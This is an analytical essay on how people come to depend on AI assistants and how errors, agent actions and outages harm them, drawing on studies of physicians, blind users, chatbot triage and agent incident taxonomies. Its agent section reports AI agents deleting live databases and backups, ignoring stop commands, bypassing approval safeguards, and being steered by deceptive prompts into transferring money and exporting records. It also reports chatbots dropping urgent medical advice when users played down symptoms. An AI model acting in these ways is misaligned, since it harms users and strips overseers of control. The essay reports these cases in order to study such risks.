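Vulnerability is exposure to harm from events or choices that a person does not control. The political philosopher Robert Goodin made it the basis of a theory of duty in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985). He argued that our special duties to our children, friends or clients come mainly from their particular vulnerability to what we do, rather than from promises or accepted roles, as people usually explain them. In his view, the more someone's interests depend on your choices, the greater your responsibility to protect those interests.

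If Goodin is right, a provider can acquire duties to dependent users without having agreed to them. The Supreme Court's lighthouse ruling was similar, since the Coast Guard had no contract with the tug. One objection is that a stranger could then impose heavy obligations on a small software company just by building her life around its cheap app. Goodin's theory probably does give the company some duty. How much the company would have to do is a separate question, and the answer seems to depend partly on whether it encouraged her reliance or had any way of knowing about it.

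*Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) classifies vulnerability by its source, using a division by the philosophers Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds. Inherent vulnerability is part of being human and includes bodily needs, illness and dependence on care. Situational vulnerability is caused or worsened by circumstances such as poverty, isolation or bereavement. Pathogenic vulnerability is caused or worsened by a response meant to reduce harm.

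The older adult's declining memory is an inherent vulnerability, and living alone adds a situational one. Her exposure to the meal planner's faults is harder to classify. On a literal reading it is pathogenic, because it comes from something meant to help her. But a wheelchair user's exposure to flat tyres would then be pathogenic too, and a category that includes every useful aid is too broad to be useful. Xu and colleagues also describe a narrower case, which makes a better test, in which the system produces "a more dangerous vulnerability than the one it addressed." A planner that keeps her well fed and occasionally goes down does not fit that description, because the problem it creates is smaller than the one it solves.

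By the narrower test, the user's new exposure in the navigation case is situational while the assistant works and the programme still has room. It becomes pathogenic if the assistant disappears after the programme has closed its list, because the user would then have less help than if there had never been an assistant. This can happen even if the directions have no defects. The small-business owner's exposure is situational throughout, because the owner took up AI tools to run the business better and had no earlier vulnerability for the tools to address.

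Xu and colleagues, like Emerson, treat exposure as something that depends on circumstances rather than a fixed trait. They follow the bioethicist Florencia Luna, who holds that a person is vulnerable to something, in relation to someone, and under certain conditions. They want AI systems to look for vulnerable situations in the conversation, because lists of vulnerable groups can never be complete. This is reasonable for their subject, harm from seemingly caring replies, because a system could notice from conversation that someone is in acute distress. But it would be unlikely to notice material dependence, because a user who has turned down every other source of help may only ever ask for directions to the station.

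### Four users

Suppose a copywriter works with an assistant for six hours a day. She also subscribes to a rival service, and she wrote advertisements for fifteen years before either existed. She relies heavily on the assistant but hardly depends on it, since an outage would delay her by a few minutes. It can still harm her. If the assistant invents a statistic and she prints it, the other service and her own experience won't have protected her, because she had no reason to turn to them.

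This case shows that London and Heidari's phrase "faults, flaws, or errors" covers two kinds of exposure. People notice an outage, so the harm depends on what alternatives they have. An unnoticed error can harm anyone who relies on the output, however many alternatives they have, because an alternative helps with errors only if they use it to check the output.

The traveller without a phrasebook uses a translation assistant perhaps twice a year. In a small town, her son has an allergic reaction, and nobody at the pharmacy speaks her language. For that half hour she depends on the assistant about as much as anyone can, because she desperately needs to be understood and has no other way to manage it. London and Heidari write of people who "come to rely" on a system, which suggests a habit, but their reasoning doesn't require one. As with the ventilator, most of the stakes come from the medical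 emergency. Her reliance adds to them only if, without the assistant, she would have packed the phrasebook or stayed somewhere less remote.

Suppose the visually impaired user knows that the assistant misdescribes one junction in 200. They follow its routes but always listen for traffic before stepping off the kerb. Their reliance is well calibrated, but if the service shuts down, they are in the same position as someone who thought it infallible. Accurate beliefs about an assistant remove overreliance but do not reduce dependence, because knowing how often a system fails does not give the user an alternative.

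A fully calibrated user would also have judged how long the service was likely to last and joined the programme just in case, which is a reason to tell users more about a service's future. But this information helps only people who have a fallback to keep. The older adult with no daughter or neighbour could have perfect information about her planner and still have nobody to cook for her.

Overreliance can even fall while dependence grows. If the provider improves the navigation so much that errors become negligible, a user who trusted it blindly no longer relies on it more than its performance warrants, though they have changed nothing. They may also have less reason than ever to maintain an alternative.

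Finally, imagine a man whose daughter has set up an assistant to read his post and pay his bills, but who thinks the bank does it. London and Heidari's account covers him, since they note that people affected by a system may not know it exists. Emerson's definition also covers him, since the "goals" in it include benefits that a person obtains without being aware of them. The man acts on the expectation that his bills will get paid, so he relies on whatever pays them. But he cannot be well or badly calibrated about an assistant he has never heard of, and he will not arrange a backup for it.

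### Measuring dependence

Many people are probably in a milder version of his position, knowing that they use an assistant but not how much they would miss it. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this in which ten frequent users in South Korea, most of them students, tried to go four working days without any AI chatbot. Together they wrote 200 diary entries about moments when they wanted one, and they were interviewed afterwards.

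Participants often underestimated how long their work would take. An English teacher had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime, and others put tasks off until the study was over. Several disliked using the alternatives they had. They felt they would burden colleagues by asking for help, and one feared looking like a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who asks others what he could easily look up. Yet two of those who did ask found people more helpful than the chatbot. In Emerson's terms, other help was available but had drawbacks, which at least some participants seem to have overestimated.

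The study is very small, and its design presumably left out people who could not do without an assistant for four days. One student said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week.

Oh and colleagues chose participants using the LLM-D12 questionnaire. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it separates instrumental dependency, which concerns tasks, from relational dependency, which is emotional. Oh and colleagues used only the instrumental questions, which are scored from 6 to 36. The participant with the lowest score, 16, used chatbots more than 20 times a day. The two who used them least, 6 to 10 times a day, scored 25 and 26, slightly above the group's average of 24. Ten people are too few to establish a pattern, but the scores suggest that even this questionnaire measures something other than frequency of use.

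de Souza Santos and colleagues surveyed 119 software professionals in 17 countries and tried to measure dependence, overreliance and addiction separately. They define dependence as the integration of a tool into routine work because it is useful. Their five dependence questions ask how often people think about using AI tools, plan to use them more, reflect on past exchanges, and turn to them when uncertain or restless. Most respondents answered "often" or "very often". None of the five asks what respondents would do without the tools, so the copywriter with excellent backups could score at the top.

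The overreliance questions have a similar problem. One is whether respondents would be comfortable putting AI-written code into live products without human review. This does bear on overreliance, and most said no. The other two are how often they favour AI over documentation or discussion with peers, and how often they have ignored coworkers or meetings and trusted AI to finish their work. Answers to these don't necessarily show overreliance, since preferring AI to documentation is overreliance only if the documentation is better.

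In the most informative question, which was open-ended, the researchers asked people to imagine arriving at work one day without access to any AI tool. Forty-five described slower or less efficient work, and 35 expected little or no effect, including one who said he would go back to Google and to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Another 19 gave answers that the researchers associated with overreliance, such as waiting until the tool came back. Only a few described an emotional reaction, which is hard to reconcile with the fixed-choice answers, where respondents frequently reported feeling restless or irritable when they could not use the tools. The researchers conclude that use in this group is habitual rather than compulsive, and the open-ended answers support this conclusion.

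Those answers come closer to Emerson's idea of dependence, because people were describing their alternatives. But they were predictions about a single day. The South Korean participants, who actually went without, found the work slower than they had expected, and some of the 35 might too. The sample, recruited mainly through the online research platform Prolific, was not meant to represent the profession, so the counts show a range of situations but not how common each one is.

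A study of young adults found the opposite mismatch, in which people called themselves dependent but scored low on dependence scales. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), Milton, Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used AI chatbots at least once a week, recruited in the summer of 2025 through Prolific and a newsletter for interns. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent on chatbots. Yet on every published dependence scale in the study, both this group and the other 216 scored on the "disagree" side overall.

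Those scales draw largely on clinical ideas of addiction. One statement, from a scale of affective dependence, is that the respondent could not bear to lose access to AI chatbots. The median answer in both groups was 1 out of 5, the strongest disagreement. The self-described dependent users went to chatbots more often, typically several times a day rather than several times a week, but session length did not distinguish the groups. When the dependent users explained what they meant by dependence, they talked about constant use, saving time, and handing over learning, decisions and emotional matters. Only five of the 74 mentioned companionship.

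Milton and colleagues take this as evidence that the scales miss how people experience dependence. They are probably right that distress is a poor measure of it, but the young adults' accounts do not establish who would be stuck without AI, either. One student said he had relied on AI completely to pass a mathematics class, which may well be dependence in Emerson's sense. Many others described asking a chatbot before trying a search engine or thinking for themselves, though they could still do both.

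Of the published statements, "Honestly, I always need AI chatbots to be available" comes closest to measuring whether a person has alternatives. The visually impaired user could truthfully agree with it, but so could an anxious person with a dozen alternatives. The traveller would have disagreed with it on all but one day of the year. On the statement about not being able to bear the loss, a calm person who could no longer leave the house alone might score as low as someone who had never needed help.

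To measure dependence as Emerson defined it, researchers would have to ask people which particular tasks the assistant does for them, what they would do if it stopped tonight, how long that would take to arrange and what it would cost. Even then, they would learn only what people believe about their alternatives. The man who thinks his bank pays his bills, when in fact the assistant does, would answer honestly and not appear to depend on the assistant.

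## Errors in what an assistant says and does

Suppose the assistant that pays this man's bills sends his rent to the wrong account. If his daughter reads the bank statement that week, he may get the money back. If nobody looks until the landlord complains, the man may lose the money and owe a late fee. A mistake like this usually does lasting harm only if the user doesn't notice it, the user or the assistant acts on it, and nobody can undo the result.

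The harm stops if any link in this chain breaks. When the older adult's meal planner suggests a dish that clashes with her medication, she is safe if she spots the clash or happens not to cook that night. If she eats it and feels ill, a doctor may still be able to treat her successfully.

Dependence mostly weakens the second link. People often hand over a task because they can't do it themselves, and someone who can't do a task often can't check it either. A person who could never plan a week of meals may still notice that the plan has no dinner on Thursday. But the older adult no longer catches foods that clash with her medication, which is the mistake that matters most. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on AI in medical education, reports more generally that people are more likely to defer to an AI's output when it is harder to confirm independently.

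Other people could check but don't. The copywriter who printed an invented statistic could have looked it up in a few minutes. Experiments with doctors help separate these two reasons, because a doctor can assess a diagnosis without the assistant.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice too readily and to disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The review's clearest experimental estimate comes from Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions from a simulated AI that the radiologists believed was a real new product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms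 correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice. A real product that was wrong 30% of the time might soon lose its users' trust, but one that was wrong once in a thousand cases might get even less scrutiny, so it is hard to know which way the result is biased.

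*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the other group. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT.

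These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups had sound advice. If the planted errors account for the whole gap in reasoning scores, the physicians lost about 23 points on the cases where the advice was wrong. The trial had no group working without AI, so it didn't test whether faulty advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that did. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, and incorrect advice made their decisions significantly less accurate than when they worked alone.

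Doctors also make mistakes without AI, sometimes the same ones. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations that 13 family doctors in Spain held with simulated patients, using deliberately difficult cases. In some consultations, the doctors saw live suggestions from an assistant running on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The doctors' top three diagnoses included the right one 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% of the time without it.

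When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave a matching first diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations. Doctors who couldn't see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 38.8%, presumably because the cases themselves were misleading. Automation bias therefore probably doesn't explain all the matches in the first group. The difference between the two figures was not statistically significant, and the study was small and came partly from Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant. Still, the comparison is a useful check on research that counts every accepted error as overreliance.

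Later models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but this matters less where researchers plant the errors. They are measuring what doctors do with a wrong answer, and a better model changes only how often doctors get one.

### What the public gets from medical chatbots

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health have no medical training. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants could not tell AI-generated answers from doctors'. They rated even the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' and were willing to act on them. People who are willing to act on advice in an experiment may not do so in practice, but *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation.

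It is hard to measure how often the advice is wrong. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, on triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers ran each one under 16 conditions. They report in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that the system rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were.

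In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out that this figure rests on only four of the 60 cases. The system also had to choose one of four letters and could not ask questions, which isn't how people use a chatbot. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health, so they gave the same 60 cases to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original prompts, 81.8% of the answers fell within the range of urgency that Ramaswamy and colleagues had accepted. On the four emergency cases, the models rated the urgency too low in 17% of answers, all for the same asthma case.

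When the models could answer those four cases in their own words, the rate rose to 50%. But all of these "failures" were advice to see a doctor the same day instead of going to the emergency department immediately, and many of the free-text answers told the patient to go if some further sign was present. Free text could also have the opposite effect. On a separate asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 trials when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general claim that chatbots miss half of emergencies, but it does support the claim that roughly one triage answer in five is too cautious or not cautious enough, at least for models from early 2026, which have since had successors.

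All these tests leave out the patient. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford (2025) had 1,298 people in the UK take the patient's role. Participants were given medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what they should do about it. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any source they liked. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group. Users left out symptoms that mattered, and in many conversations the model mentioned a relevant condition that the user didn't include in their answer.

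These errors arise in the exchange between user and model, and a model that knows more medicine will not necessarily fix them. *SIM-UT* (2026) found a more recent example in triage chatbots running on ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma, an open medical model. The chatbots recognised emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy and suspected meningitis in a child, but often withdrew their urgent advice when a simulated user played down the symptoms. In a version for Kenya, the chatbot initially kept its urgent advice in only two of nine such scenarios. After the developers changed its instructions and the software that routes messages around the model, versions running on ChatGPT and MedGemma kept the advice in all nine.

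Simulated users are a weak substitute for real ones. Bean and colleagues found that tests with simulated patients did not predict the failures they saw with people. But the failure in *SIM-UT* is plausible, and user feedback is unlikely to reveal it, because someone who has just played down a symptom wants to hear that it's nothing and will probably rate a reply that says so as helpful.

A reply can also contain the right advice and still fail the person reading it. *CARE-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a user who types only "I feel dizzy." The right response is to ask for more information. The chatbot did ask, but at the end of a longer reply that a dizzy person might not finish reading. Whether this counts as a model error is partly a matter of definition, but it makes little difference to a user who didn't get the help.

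### Checking a picture one cannot see

Blind and low-vision people use AI to describe things they can't see, such as the label on a pill bottle, so they can't check a doubtful description by looking, as a sighted person could. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app running on GPT-4o for two weeks. The app described their photos and answered follow-up questions, and the participants recorded 551 uses.

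The descriptions were accurate, averaging 2.9 out of 3, but 22.2% of the answers to follow-up questions were incorrect. When the question concerned text or graphics, 34.6% of the answers contained at least one invented detail. Many of these errors were impossible to spot by listening, such as a dose of 100 mg where the label had 200 mg, or the wrong cooking time for a recipe. Participants still found the app trustworthy, rating it 3.76 out of 5 on average.

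In an earlier study, the same researchers had tested an app that used an older kind of captioning model. Only 32% of its descriptions matched how a person would describe the scene, and its users were sceptical and rather dissatisfied. Users trusted the newer app more because it made fewer errors. But *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026) notes that as trust grew, users also used it in high-stakes situations such as inspecting medical records. Participants in the diary study asked it to identify medicines, confirm doses and check food for allergens, tasks in which an error could do more damage.

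In London and Heidari's account, whether a vulnerable person is under threat depends on how likely a fault is. Given these figures, anyone who relied on this app alone to read medicine labels was under threat in an ordinary sense. Newer models probably read labels better than GPT-4o did, so this may not be true of an app installed today.

Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, found that blind users check an assistant's answers with their other senses or by asking a sighted person. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, add that people retake the photo from another angle or run it through several apps. Users also judge descriptions by context, since an app that reports an accordion in the kitchen has probably made a mistake. Context exposes only implausible errors, so it wouldn't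 help someone whose app misread 100 mg as 200 mg. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which blind people using object-recognition tools caught only about half of the errors.

People also check more when more is at stake. One participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) would accept an AI's answer for minor conveniences but would double-check anything about medicine. This is sensible, and it suggests that blind users are not simply credulous. But the same research found that participants tended to blame themselves for the AI's errors, reasoning "garbage in, garbage out". Unlike a sighted person, who can see whether a photo is blurred, a blind user often can't tell whether the photo was bad or the model invented something. Taking another photo may help only if the first one was bad.

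### When the assistant has already acted

A user can read an assistant's advice and decide not to follow it. An agent, an AI system that takes actions towards a user's goal, can act before the user has a chance to refuse. A journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If Operator had only been able to report what it found, the worst outcome would have been a poor set of options.

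The egg incident is one of 695 in Wang, Zhu and colleagues' *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of how interactions between people and agents fail. The researchers took the incidents from two public repositories, sorted them into 12 failure modes, and recorded whether the user took part in each step or the agent led the task. Six of the modes correspond closely to links in the chain from error to harm.

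| What goes wrong for the user | Failure mode | Incidents | Of these, agent led the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't notice | Failure goes undetected | 152 | 38 |
| Doesn't notice | Limited visibility | 38 | 19 |
| Can't refuse or stop it | Insufficient control | 81 | 36 |
| Can't refuse or stop it | No timely intervention | 60 | 54 |
| Can't refuse or stop it | Intervention or handoff failure | 42 | 17 |
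| Can't undo it | No effective repair | 42 | 20 |

An incident can appear in more than one row. The counts cover only what people noticed and reported, so they don't show how often agents fail, and Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from their relative sizes. All 12 modes occurred both when the user took part in each step and when the agent led. However, the agent was leading in 54 of the 60 incidents in which the user saw the problem but had no time to act.

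PocketOS, a software company, gave a coding agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, a routine task in a staging environment, which is a copy of a system that engineers use for testing. The agent found an access token, a kind of password for software, issued for managing web domains. Nobody had realised that the token also gave permission to delete the company's live data. In about nine seconds, the agent deleted the live database and all the backups stored at the same level. Nobody could have stepped in that quickly, and the company lost the backups it would have used to recover.

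In the other incident, the user noticed the mistake in time but couldn't prevent the damage. A director of alignment at Meta saw an OpenClaw agent start deleting the emails in her Gmail inbox. She used her phone to send it repeated commands to stop, but it carried on. By the time she got to her computer and ended the process, more than 200 emails were permanently lost. Few users would be better equipped to recognise an agent's mistake, but she had no control that worked from where she was.

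Permissions can outlast the purpose they were granted for. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access when it was assigned to fix a bug. Two people normally had to approve changes to live systems, but the engineer's access let the agent bypass this. It deleted and recreated the environment it was working in, and an Amazon cloud service in mainland China went offline for about 13 hours. Similarly, if the older adult lets an assistant use her bank card for one large grocery order and never withdraws the permission, the assistant could still charge the card the next time it misreads a request.

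Small errors can also build up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, it will complete 50 steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time. Real agents catch some of their own errors, so this calculation overstates the problem, but unnoticed errors can spread widely. Lovable's website-building agent wrote a reversed login check, which blocked authorized users and let in unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went live with this flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records. Sometimes no single mistake can be identified. Over three weeks, customers persuaded a Claude agent running an office vending business to cut prices, give away stock and buy a live fish, until the business went broke.

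Outsiders can also misdirect an agent on purpose, because an agent that takes instructions in ordinary language may follow them from the wrong person. An attacker who got into the dashboard of a trading agent used deceptive prompts to make it transfer about $106,200 in cryptocurrency, and nobody saw the queued instructions until the money had gone. At a financial services firm, an agent exported 45,000 customer records after someone phrased the request as routine administration. People who give an agent access to their accounts are therefore exposed to anyone who can get a message to it, as well as to the assistant's own mistakes, which are the main risk for people who rely on it for advice.

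### Can't users just check?

Asking users to check what the assistant gives them has several problems as a general answer to these errors, though many people will favor it and OpenAI's terms ask for roughly that. Checking is sound advice for a copywriter with a surprising statistic. The most basic problem with relying on it more generally is the effort it takes.

If the meal planner gets 999 recipes in 1,000 right and checking each one against a list of medicines takes three minutes, the user will spend about 50 hours checking for every bad recipe she finds. Whether checking is worthwhile depends on the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do, so it makes sense to check only the risky outputs, as the blind participant did with medicine. But the user then has to recognise which outputs are risky, which is hard because a recipe that interacts with a heart drug looks like any other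 recipe.

Checking can also take as much work as doing the task. Asking a sighted neighbour to confirm what the app read from a label takes as much of the neighbour's time as asking them to read the label. If a user has to do this every time, the assistant helps her very little.

Warnings are easy to give, but people stop responding to them. The Pakistani physicians had 20 hours of training and still followed planted errors. Wang and colleagues include a more extreme case, in which a man who had used Tesla's Autopilot for months died when the car drove under a lorry. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual warnings and six audible ones. The system had worked for months, so each warning would have seemed like another false alarm.

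Confirmation prompts, which make an agent ask before it acts, give the user back the chance to refuse. A prompt before the purchase would probably have stopped Operator from buying the eggs. But Wang and colleagues argue that prompts can fail. The agent may skip the prompt, or there may be no prompt for the one operation that matters. The agent may also inherit the authority of the person who was supposed to approve, as Kiro did, or the user may start approving everything out of habit. They infer this from incidents and earlier research, and incidents can't show how often confirmation works, because a deletion that somebody refused never reaches a repository. Prompts can still help, probably most when they are rare and the user understands what they are approving. That understanding is difficult for someone who delegated the task because they didn't understand it.

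Explanations are more promising, since a user who can follow the assistant's reasoning might find the flaw in it, but the evidence is mixed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found that the format matters. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked without AI, while the others received a bare diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4. The radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI.

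The list was meant to encourage doctors to consider alternatives, but it seems to have done the opposite. When both the top diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, 80.0% of answers from radiologists with the list matched the wrong diagnosis, compared with about 30% for each of the other formats. Perhaps a list of five diagnoses, each with a justification, gives the impression that the alternatives have already been weighed. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning is less certain than it first appears, because GPT-4 was also slightly more accurate in that format. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4's accuracy was the same in every format, the advantage disappeared, although they note that this excluded many of the cases where AI help had made a difference.

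An assistant's reasoning also helps only readers who can judge it. The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years' experience. A fluent explanation of a wrong answer may only make that answer more persuasive to a patient or a person with cognitive decline.

The checks with the best evidence give the user help in judging the content. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, a newer model than in the earlier trial, and again planted serious errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. Those physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the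 others. The plausible range is 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be small, and the design doesn't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure.

Chen and colleagues used a similar idea for blind users. Their prototype has three models each describe the same photo three times, then reports where the nine descriptions agree and disagree. If one model reads "6mg" and another "8mg", the user learns that the number is doubtful without having to see the label. In a study with 15 blind and low-vision people, participants identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims as with a single description, and 14 preferred the prototype. It automates what many of them already did by switching between apps. In *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), blind participants explored an image by touch in several layers and became more sceptical of AI errors than when they only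 read captions.

A second opinion from other models is of limited use because the models may share a mistake. If all nine descriptions give the wrong dose, the prototype will show that they agree, and the user will be more confident than before. The prototype also makes people trust the descriptions less overall, which is an improvement only if they lose trust mainly in the wrong claims. Even so, it restores some of the second link for people who had little chance of checking for themselves.

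For actions, it may be easier to work on the last link. Wang and colleagues observe that most of the controls in their incidents only let users hand over a task completely or shut the whole system down. They want more options in between, such as limits that the user sets before the agent starts and actions that can be undone. These limits have to restrict what the software is able to do. Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database despite explicit instructions not to change anything, because an instruction in a prompt is only more input to the agent and doesn't block any action. Google's Antigravity agent wiped an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. If the software had only allowed it to delete files by moving them to the bin, the user could have restored them in a few minutes.

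Limits of this kind suit dependent users well because they work even if the user never notices the error. A monthly spending cap, for example, would contain the older adult's losses from a duplicated grocery order. No such cap exists for advice, since she can't undo having eaten the wrong meal. Someone or something else has to catch the mistake, perhaps a pharmacist who reviews the plan each month or a separate program that checks every recipe against her prescriptions.

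## Outages, altered behaviour and discontinued services

A monthly spending cap or an attentive pharmacist can protect the older adult from an assistant that does the wrong thing, but does little to help when the assistant stops working or behaves differently after an update. How much an outage harms her depends on whether she can manage without the assistant until service returns.

Outages, changes in an assistant's behaviour and discontinued services differ in how much warning people get and how much they can recover.

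| What happens | Usual warning | What the user can get back |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary outage | None | The whole service, usually within hours, but not a missed deadline |
| Changed behaviour | Often none, and the user may not notice | The old behaviour, if the provider restores it |
| Lost access through a price rise, regional block or banned account | Often some weeks for a price rise, little or none for a block or ban | The service, if the user can pay, get round the block or win an appeal |
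| Permanent closure | Anything from none to several months | Stored data, if the provider allows people to export it |

These categories overlap. When a provider retires a model but keeps the chatbot running, users who wanted that model experience this as a discontinued service, while other users experience it as altered behaviour.

### How often assistants go down

The company Ookla runs Downdetector, a site where people report problems with online services. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) describes Ookla's analysis of 3.72 million reports from US users between 1 January 2025 and 16 April 2026. The reports cover ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, but also the cloud platforms Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, so not all of them are complaints about AI.

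Ookla counted a "high-signal disruption day" whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. The four AI services had 6 such days between them in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for 7, Copilot for 3 and ChatGPT for 2.

It is doubtful that Claude broke down on 39 days out of 90, or that AI services became eight times less reliable within a year, because of the way Ookla set the threshold. Claude received almost no reports until mid-July 2025, when its user base grew. This quiet period covers roughly 195 of the 471 days, so Claude's median for the whole period must fall among the quieter days of the months that followed. Once Claude had many more users, a fairly modest problem could produce ten times that many reports. ChatGPT already had a huge audience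 and therefore a high median. It had only two high-signal days in early 2026, yet it accounts for four of the five largest days in the data, including about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025.

Growth is probably not the whole explanation, because Anthropic's incident log was also long. IsDown's *AI systems status report February 2026* (2026) counts 55 incidents that Anthropic reported that month, compared with 23 for OpenAI. Anthropic's incidents lasted about 282 hours in total, equivalent to 42% of the month. This total doesn't measure how long Claude was unavailable, because incidents can overlap and a provider may keep one open while only a few requests fail or only one model has trouble.

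The providers' uptime figures look much better. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* found that in early September 2026 OpenAI reported 99.64% availability for ChatGPT over the previous 90 days, and Anthropic reported 99.4% for the Claude website, or about eight and 13 hours of downtime respectively. But OpenAI warns that its figures are aggregates and that availability varies with a customer's subscription, model and features. On another date, its status page showed 99.95% for ordinary conversations and 99.55% for the ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks. Over 90 days, that is about one hour of downtime for conversations and nearly ten for the agent. Someone who has the agent order their groceries may therefore get much less reliable service than someone who only asks ChatGPT for recipes.

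User reports can reveal an outage sooner than status pages, which providers maintain themselves and which, according to Notebookcheck, often lag behind what users are seeing. A surge in reports is good evidence that something has gone wrong and of roughly when it started, but it doesn't show how many requests failed, how long any one person was without the service, or whether anybody was harmed. People can also blame the wrong company, since a failure at Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud platform may look like a broken chatbot. Reports also miss people who don't know they rely on an assistant, such as the man whose daughter set one up to pay his bills.

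### The overlapping outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, US time, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common, but it is unusual for all three to fail at once.

Claude's main incident ran from 13:26 to 16:16 UTC. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that Grok's problems began at 13:30 and that some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), a routing error began blocking some people from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex at about 14:43. OpenAI applied a fix at about 15:17 but later recorded another period of errors. For about half an hour, all three services were unavailable to some of their users.

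Reports to Downdetector peaked at more than 35,000 for ChatGPT, about 1,400 for Claude and about 1,200 for Grok. Claude's incident lasted much longer than OpenAI's routing error, so the counts probably reflect how many people use each service more than how severe each failure was. Downdetector also received around 500 reports about Gemini, but Google did not confirm an outage.

The companies did not confirm a common cause, though many people assumed one. OpenAI blamed its routing error, and Anthropic an "infrastructure issue". SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, said its computing centre in Memphis had an outage. *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (Bell, 2026) reported that the company apologised to those partners without naming them. Anthropic could be one of them, since it rents the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis from SpaceX, for $1.25 billion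 a month according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). That would connect Claude's outage with Grok's, but it would not explain OpenAI's routing error. Other accounts blamed Microsoft's Azure cloud in the eastern United States, but Notebookcheck found no entry for that region in Microsoft's incident history for the day.

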